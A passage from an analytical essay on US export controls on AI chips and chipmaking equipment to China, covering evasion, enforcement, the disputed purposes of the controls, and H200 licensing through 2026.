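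In *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*, published by CSIS in 2023, Allen went further, reporting that the controls had set back SMIC, YMTC and two other leading Chinese firms by years. A few months later, Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor that SMIC had made. SMIC had kept its 14-nanometre line and was making more advanced chips than before.

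SMIC did this without EUV scanners. As Harithas and Schumacher explain, it used older immersion scanners and split each fine pattern into several coarser ones, which it printed one after another. TSMC had made its first 7-nanometre chips the same way, and Khan and Flynn had expected China to do the same.

The October 2022 rules could do little about Dutch and Japanese scanners. Kendler told the briefing that the new list of restricted machines covered tools made only in the United States. Allen had called the lack of allied controls a major weakness, and by April 2023 he was listing allied cooperation as a fifth part of the policy. The Netherlands and Japan announced their own restrictions in March 2023. The Dutch restrictions covered ASML's most advanced immersion scanners, but Chinese factories had already had years to buy them. Allen had also warned that China was hoarding equipment, and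 that nobody yet knew what the effect would be.

Other gaps lasted until 2024. Harithas and Schumacher report that equipment from factories outside the United States could legally go to an advanced Chinese chip factory as long as no US person was involved. SMIC also had an automated bridge carrying silicon wafers between an advanced factory and an older one. A supplier could sell machines to the older factory, where the rules were looser, and in practice equip both. In 2024 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment and told suppliers to treat such a connection as a warning sign.

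The phone is strong evidence against the claim that the controls had lowered the technical level of the best chips Chinese factories could make, but much weaker evidence about how many they could make or at what cost. Printing a pattern in several steps takes more machine time, and a company can sell a phone at a loss for prestige. IFP's very low estimate of China's AI chip output in 2025 suggests that the controls on machines have limited technical level far less than quantity, which matters a great deal for training large AI models.

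Memory may be another reason for the low output. AI processors depend on high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. None of Allen's four measures stopped China from buying it. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron made essentially all of it in 2023, and Huawei's best AI processors used Samsung's. In 2024 BIS banned sales to China of all but the older types. Harithas and Schumacher think this ban could be more effective than controlling the processors themselves.

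### Evasion and enforcement

Allen pointed out in 2022 that no US export control depended on who owned a company. The rules covered an American firm's data centre in China but not a Chinese firm's data centre in India. He imagined Chinese cloud companies buying 10% more chips than their overseas data centres needed and smuggling the extras into China.

Chinese companies did not need to smuggle chips into China if they could use them abroad, which was simpler. BIS wrote in 2023 that, according to credible reports, Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) announced a worldwide licence requirement for companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, which closed the gap that Allen had described.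 BIS did not yet restrict renting computing power from foreign cloud companies, but asked for public comments on it.

Shell companies were harder to deal with. Allen wrote that a Chinese organisation can replace one in days or weeks, while BIS had failed to put even the well-known chip designer Cambricon on the Entity List in time for the October 7 announcement. He was somewhat reassured by another rule change that day, which let BIS cut off a company within 60 days if it could not verify the company's identity. BIS remained slow to list known firms. Harithas and Schumacher name several chipmakers with links to Huawei, including SwaySure, that faced few or no restrictions until BIS listed them with more than a hundred other companies in 2024.

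Allen thought the burden on BIS itself was perhaps the most important weakness. Six months after the rules came out, he told a congressional commission on China that BIS analysts worked mainly with Google searches and Microsoft Excel, and that the government databases they used often crashed (Allen, 2023, *China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies*). He and two CSIS colleagues had proposed an extra $44.6 million a year for better technology, 48 more enforcement staff and secure offices.

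Later smuggling cases involved much larger sums. Harithas and Schumacher cite investigations that found single orders worth more than $100 million, some for complete servers as well as chips. These investigations show that large-scale smuggling was possible, but not what share of China's chips were smuggled, because investigators see only the cases they uncover.

The testimony was more cautious than the 2022 report. Allen told the commission that the measures should hold back Chinese AI "in theory", but that evasion was significant and growing. Like Matheny, he considered equipment easiest to control, and he added that the machines need support after the sale. He said China evaded the rules most flagrantly on chips, and that it "too often succeeds."

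Elsewhere in the testimony, Allen said the main limits on AI development in China, as in the United States, were data, money and skilled people. He said data was a particular problem for weapons because an army in peacetime has few chances to record the conditions its missiles or robotic tanks would face in battle. If he was right, chip controls may slow some military uses of AI less than the 2022 report implied.

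### Whether China would have sought self-sufficiency anyway

By 2023, Allen had a second answer to the objection that chip controls push China to replace American technology. In the CSIS report on China's strategy, he argued that China's leaders had decided to do this in April 2018, when the United States barred the telecoms company ZTE from buying American chips because it had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran. ZTE came close to bankruptcy within months and survived because President Trump intervened at Xi Jinping's request.

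Allen gave several kinds of evidence that this was the turning point:

- In July 2018, a newspaper of China's science ministry published a series on 35 technologies for which China depended on foreign suppliers. Seven of them concerned chips.
- That November, Xi spoke of being forced onto "the road of self-reliance", and state media cut the phrase from their international editions.
- In 2019, the government added $35 billion to its main chip investment fund, which had started with $21 billion, and it began to favour projects that reduced dependence on foreign suppliers.
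- Chinese companies started to stockpile chips and machines well beyond what they needed.

A senior US official told CSIS that on a scale of one to ten, China's efforts to become self-sufficient were "already an eleven" before October 7. Allen concluded that the United States was already facing most of the downsides of such controls and, since it could no longer talk China out of seeking self-sufficiency, had to make sure the attempt failed.

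This is a good argument about the Chinese state, but the objection Allen set out in 2022 was mainly about customers. By his figures, Chinese AI companies were still buying nearly all their AI chips from Nvidia four years after the ZTE crisis. Whatever their government wanted, they had not switched to Chinese designs while better chips were on sale, and the controls gave them a reason to switch that the ZTE crisis had not.

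Allen's original answer is stronger, because he accepts that the controls will send customers to Chinese designers and claims only that those designers will be unable to get enough good chips made. China's low output of AI chips in 2025 supports that claim, but his answer depends on the equipment controls remaining effective.

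## The dispute over what the controls were for

The October 7 rules ended sales of the best AI chips to everyone in China, although CSET's early papers had advised the United States to keep selling to most Chinese buyers. Doug O'Laughlin of the consultancy SemiAnalysis told The Wire China that the complete ban was one of the biggest surprises in the policy.

The case for such a ban depends on what the government was trying to prevent. If the danger comes from particular users, such as a weapons laboratory, the United States can refuse them and sell to everyone else. If the danger is the total computing power that China can put into AI, any large buyer is a concern, because even an ordinary internet company might train the country's most capable system. Officials have given both reasons. Some critics suspect that the United States really wanted an economic advantage or something to bargain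 with.

### Keeping chips from the Chinese military

In June 2022, four months before the rules, CSET itself published evidence that selective sales were failing. For *Silicon Twist*, Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues searched 66,000 purchase records that Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies had published in 2020. They found 24 contracts for a total of 97 AI chips. Nvidia, Intel and other American companies had designed nearly all of them, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea had made them. The researchers found no orders for Chinese-designed high-end AI chips.

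The Chinese military bought chips through Chinese intermediaries. None of the seven that CSET identified was on a US list of restricted buyers, and probably none of the chips had needed a licence. CSET concluded that end-user controls were unlikely to be enough. A supplier on the Entity List is easy to replace, and the military also buys finished AI systems from universities and private companies, which could buy American chips themselves.

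Fedasiuk and colleagues proposed controlling chips by their technical features, whoever the buyer was, and wanted Taiwan and South Korea to take part. They advised against an embargo on AI chips for China because it would alienate partners in the region and endanger the American chip industry in the long run.

Like CSET's proposal, the October 7 rules apply to any chip above certain speeds. But BIS adopted a presumption of denial for those chips, which amounts to the embargo CSET had warned against. BIS also acted without the allied agreement that CSET thought necessary. Biden had approved the plan by early 2022, so *Silicon Twist* probably gave officials a better argument for a decision they had already made.

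The contracts also match the rules less closely than they first appear to. In May 2020, Nvidia introduced the A100, which only just exceeded the October limits. Few if any of the 97 chips can have been that powerful, so the new limits would have covered almost none of them.

In his CSIS report, Allen gave military-civil fusion as the reason for a country-wide ban, as BIS did. The United States already had a policy of not selling chips for Chinese military use, and he reasoned that the only realistic way to enforce it was to stop selling to anyone in China. But this reasoning applies equally to the weaker chips that BIS still allowed, so the government must have had another reason to single out chips for large data centres.

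Some critics doubt that the military was ever the real concern. Dean Ball, a lead writer of the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan, called the military rationale "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves." He said the Chinese military would use AI however it wanted, whether or not China could buy Nvidia's H20. An Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China that chip sales threatened security no more than sales of airliners or pickup trucks. The company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said the Chinese military "simply can't rely" on American chips.

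CSET's newer research is a better response to Huang than to Ball. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, published by McFaul and Bresnick in April 2026, describes findings from thousands of procurement documents that the Chinese military had published over three years. In hundreds of them, the military sought advanced American-designed hardware. In May 2025, a military laboratory requested sixteen H100s for electromagnetic and infrared modelling, although selling H100s to China required a US licence. Another request was for a server with H20s to run simulations, and a third was for cloud computing on Nvidia chips.

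The research is good evidence that parts of the military want Nvidia's chips, but a request does not show that anyone delivered them. McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot assess how many American chips the military uses, and many of the documents require domestic technology. Still, sixteen H100s would fill only two standard servers, and a smuggler could plausibly supply that many, so Ball may well be right that a determined military buyer can get what it needs. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick 2026) adds that some military uses, such as recognising objects in images, do not necessarily need advanced chips.

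A stronger, indirect argument is that if a shortage of chips makes Chinese companies' models worse, the military will have worse models to adopt. McFaul and Bresnick found military units asking for systems built on models from DeepSeek, which trained them on Nvidia chips. The units wanted the models for tasks such as controlling groups of unmanned vehicles, practising cyberattacks and spreading propaganda. This argument holds even if the military still gets some chips, but it requires the United States to hold back China's civilian AI companies.

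Tarun Chhabra, one of the main architects of the rules, has come close to saying that this was the plan. In a September 2025 interview with Jordan Schneider, *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he said that nuclear modelling and weapons design had been the easiest uses to explain in 2022. He said these uses were real but too small in scale for export controls to affect much, and that the development of AI language models had been "a big focus." This is a significant admission because BIS had prominently cited nuclear weapons and missiles in its official case. By the time of the interview, Chhabra had joined Anthropic, an AI company that supports strong export controls.

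### The largest possible lead in AI

Three weeks before the rules came out, Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, announced a change in the aim of export controls. Under its earlier "sliding scale" approach, the United States had tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. Sullivan said this no longer suited technologies as fundamental as advanced processors and memory chips, so the United States should keep the largest possible lead in them.

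He also said the controls on Russia had reduced its military to using chips from dishwashers. He concluded that export controls could harm a rival as well as deny it a technology, and over time could make it less capable on the battlefield.

Chhabra told Schneider that the old standard became popular only after the Soviet Union collapsed, when the United States had no rival planning to fight it. During the Cold War, the Western allies had not set out to keep the Soviets just two generations behind.

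Sullivan did not explain in his speech why AI chips in particular mattered so much in 2022. Chris McGuire, who worked on the policy at the White House, said in a 2026 interview with Sebastian Mallaby (*U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*) that officials in 2021 and 2022 had a theory that the "scaling laws" would hold. Under that theory, AI systems would keep getting much better as developers used more computing power to train them. AI could then run military logistics, make better battlefield decisions than commanders, pilot autonomous systems and give whoever had the best models an advantage in cyberattacks.

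Some officials were certain the trend would continue. McGuire thought this was a strong possibility but "not at all a guarantee." He said they all agreed the policy was worthwhile either way.

McGuire did not explain why the policy would be worthwhile if the trend failed. The most plausible argument is that denying China computing power would bring a very large advantage if computing power turned out to be decisive, and otherwise would lose American companies some sales and gain Chinese chip designers some customers. Someone who thinks the advantage would be much larger than the loss can support the ban without being confident that AI will improve quickly.

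CSET's earlier papers had warned of import substitution and harm to the American industry, and had put the loss much higher. To consider the ban worth the risk, officials had to expect more from AI, or less from selling to China, than those papers had predicted.

Officials seem to have kept CSET's main recommendation, equipment controls, while rejecting its case for chip sales. McGuire called equipment controls "the foundation" of the policy. Chhabra, like Allen, thought that China had set out to become self-sufficient well before the rules, and he challenged Schneider to name a sector in which the United States had successfully kept China "addicted" to its products. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS when the rules were issued, made the same point to The Wire China in 2026, saying that China learns a technology, undercuts foreign sellers and then takes over the market. If so, selling chips gives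 the United States little lasting influence, and China gets the computing power in the meantime.

These explanations date from 2025 and 2026, when it was much easier to believe that computing power was important. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after the rules, and officials may now remember their forecasts as clearer than they were. But the technical limits from 2022 support their account, because the limit on connection speed singles out chips for large data centres and would make little sense if the aim were to restrict single chips used in missiles.

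Officials disagreed about how large a lead over China the US should seek. According to The Wire China, when the government revised the rules in 2023, Raimondo's Commerce Department proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip roughly equivalent to the A800. The White House and three other agencies refused. Raimondo later called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand", although she had pressed allies hard to tighten their own controls.

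### Economic advantage and bargaining power

Ball thinks the controls are really about economic competition, and that the AI they affect is mostly ordinary software for consumers and businesses. Sullivan's speech gives this some support. He described technological leadership as a domestic and a national security matter, and said computing would drive prosperity as well as military power. McGuire also mentioned "tremendous economic benefits" from being ahead.

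The government seems less likely to have been trying to help American chip companies. China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 21% in 2022 to 13% in 2024, although its sales there nearly tripled in value as AI spending grew. The three largest American makers of chipmaking equipment complained that the rules put them at a disadvantage to foreign rivals. If the purpose was economic, it must have been to hold back Chinese companies that use AI, at some cost to American companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment.

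Six months before the rules, Jon Bateman, a former Pentagon official at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, argued for a more limited approach. His *Key Takeaways From “U.S.-China Technological ‘Decoupling’”* (2022) recommended large investments at home and narrow restrictions in a few strategic areas. After the rules came out, he called them "disproportionate" and a "form of economic containment" in *Foreign Policy*, as quoted by Geopolitical Economy Report, a website hostile to US policy.

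"Containment" fairly describes the controls' effect on Chinese AI companies, but that effect does not show why the US imposed the controls. A government that wanted to slow military AI by slowing all Chinese AI would have written much the same rules as one that wanted to hold back China's economy.

In *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet*, Bateman's Carnegie colleague Matt Sheehan (2022) was more concerned with a trade-off between weakening China now and keeping leverage over it later. He explained that chip designers, factories and equipment makers improve by working together, as when a factory learns from demanding designers or an equipment maker learns from good factories. As long as Chinese designers could use TSMC and Chinese factories could buy foreign machines, they had little reason to work with weaker partners at home, so they remained dependent on foreign technology.

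The October 7 rules pushed these companies to work together. In Sheehan's view, the US government was betting that losing American components and engineers would hurt them more than the new cooperation would help. He expected the damage to be devastating for one to three years. Within four to ten years, he thought China would probably find other sources of equipment and parts, mainly because companies in other countries would remove American components from their products to escape US rules. After the United States restricted satellite exports, its share of the satellite market had fallen from 73% in 1995 to 25% a decade later.

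If Sheehan was right about the trade-off, the government was using up its leverage in 2022, so bargaining power is unlikely to have been a main purpose. It could still have offered to lift the ban in return for concessions, as Khan had suggested in 2021 for the stricter equipment controls. But when The Wire China asked Estevez whether Beijing could have done anything to get the controls loosened, he named no concession and said the controls should last until China could make something as good.

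### Chip sales under the second Trump administration

Bargaining became much more important in 2025. In April, the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, which the Biden administration's limits had allowed. In May, it restricted chip design software in retaliation for Chinese limits on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. It lifted that restriction in July after China resumed some exports. That summer, it also allowed H20 sales again in exchange for 15% of the revenue.

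Matt Axelrod, who led export enforcement at BIS under Biden, noted that the United States had always denied using export controls for economic leverage. The 2025 deals make that denial hard for the Trump administration to sustain. They are poor evidence of the motives of Biden's officials, several of whom publicly opposed the deals.

In August 2025, Trump said he might let Nvidia sell China a version of its newest chips, Blackwell, with performance cut by 30% to 50%. Khan told The Wire China that selling an unlimited number would be "tantamount to canceling the chip control policy." IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), which he co-wrote, explains why. He and his co-authors expected the reduced chip, the B30A, to have half the performance of Nvidia's best model at about half the price. A Chinese company could buy twice as many, and they estimated that an AI training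 system would cost it only about 20% more than an American one.

IFP calculated that the United States would gain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if no American chips reached China, and less than 4 times as much if B30A sales went ahead. For the first figure, IFP assumed no smuggling. If smugglers took 4% of planned American production, the advantage would be about 12 times even without legal sales, which is a more realistic starting point. Legal sales would still cut that advantage by about two-thirds. IFP also assumed that China would buy about a quarter of the chips Nvidia had planned to make, but the government could license fewer. Khan's conclusion is sound for unlimited sales if the controls are meant to limit China's total computing power.

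In December 2025, Trump agreed to sales of a less powerful chip, the H200. BIS published the terms in January 2026, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, describe the main conditions:

- Shipments to China may not exceed 50% of equivalent shipments to US users.
- Sales may not delay American orders.
- Sellers must identify who will use the chips, including anyone who will use them remotely.
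- The chips must pass through a US laboratory for testing, which lets the government collect a 25% tariff.

These conditions mix all the purposes in dispute. The cap preserves some American lead, the checks on users are supposed to exclude the military, and the tariff raises money. Tang and Tran complain that the government has not said whether it wants to cap China's capability, slow its progress or merely influence how it develops. They say the H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20, and cite an estimate that the cap would allow China nearly a million H200s. Estevez said he would not have allowed the sales, because the chip was "multiples better than the line that we had drawn."

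Many members of Congress want stricter rules. By February 2026, the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to chips that foreign customers rent through the cloud. Another bill, the Match Act, would apply the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment. Estevez opposes it because he thinks it would weaken the government's position in negotiations with allies. In April, McFaul and Bresnick counted dozens of related proposals that Congress had not passed, which left decisions about chip sales largely to the administration.

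In November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released BIS's licensing records. BIS had approved 879,868 of the 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips requested for Chinese companies, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The buyers included Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, all of which are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Although the Pentagon listed some buyers only after BIS had approved their licences, anyone who accepts Allen's argument about military-civil fusion would find these approvals hard to justify.

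Far fewer chips seem to have reached China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reported that the records, dated May 2026, mark the licences as "Approved, not shipped". In July, the new head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress there had been "minimal exports" of H200s, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The following month, James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reported that Beijing had let in the first few for ByteDance and Tencent, but required both companies to keep most of their allowance outside mainland China. By November, Nvidia had said it was no longer shipping H200s to China.

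Beijing's reluctance supports Chhabra and Estevez's view that the United States cannot keep China dependent by selling it chips. It is weaker evidence that selective sales would have failed in 2022, because the controls may have helped persuade Beijing to stop relying on American suppliers.
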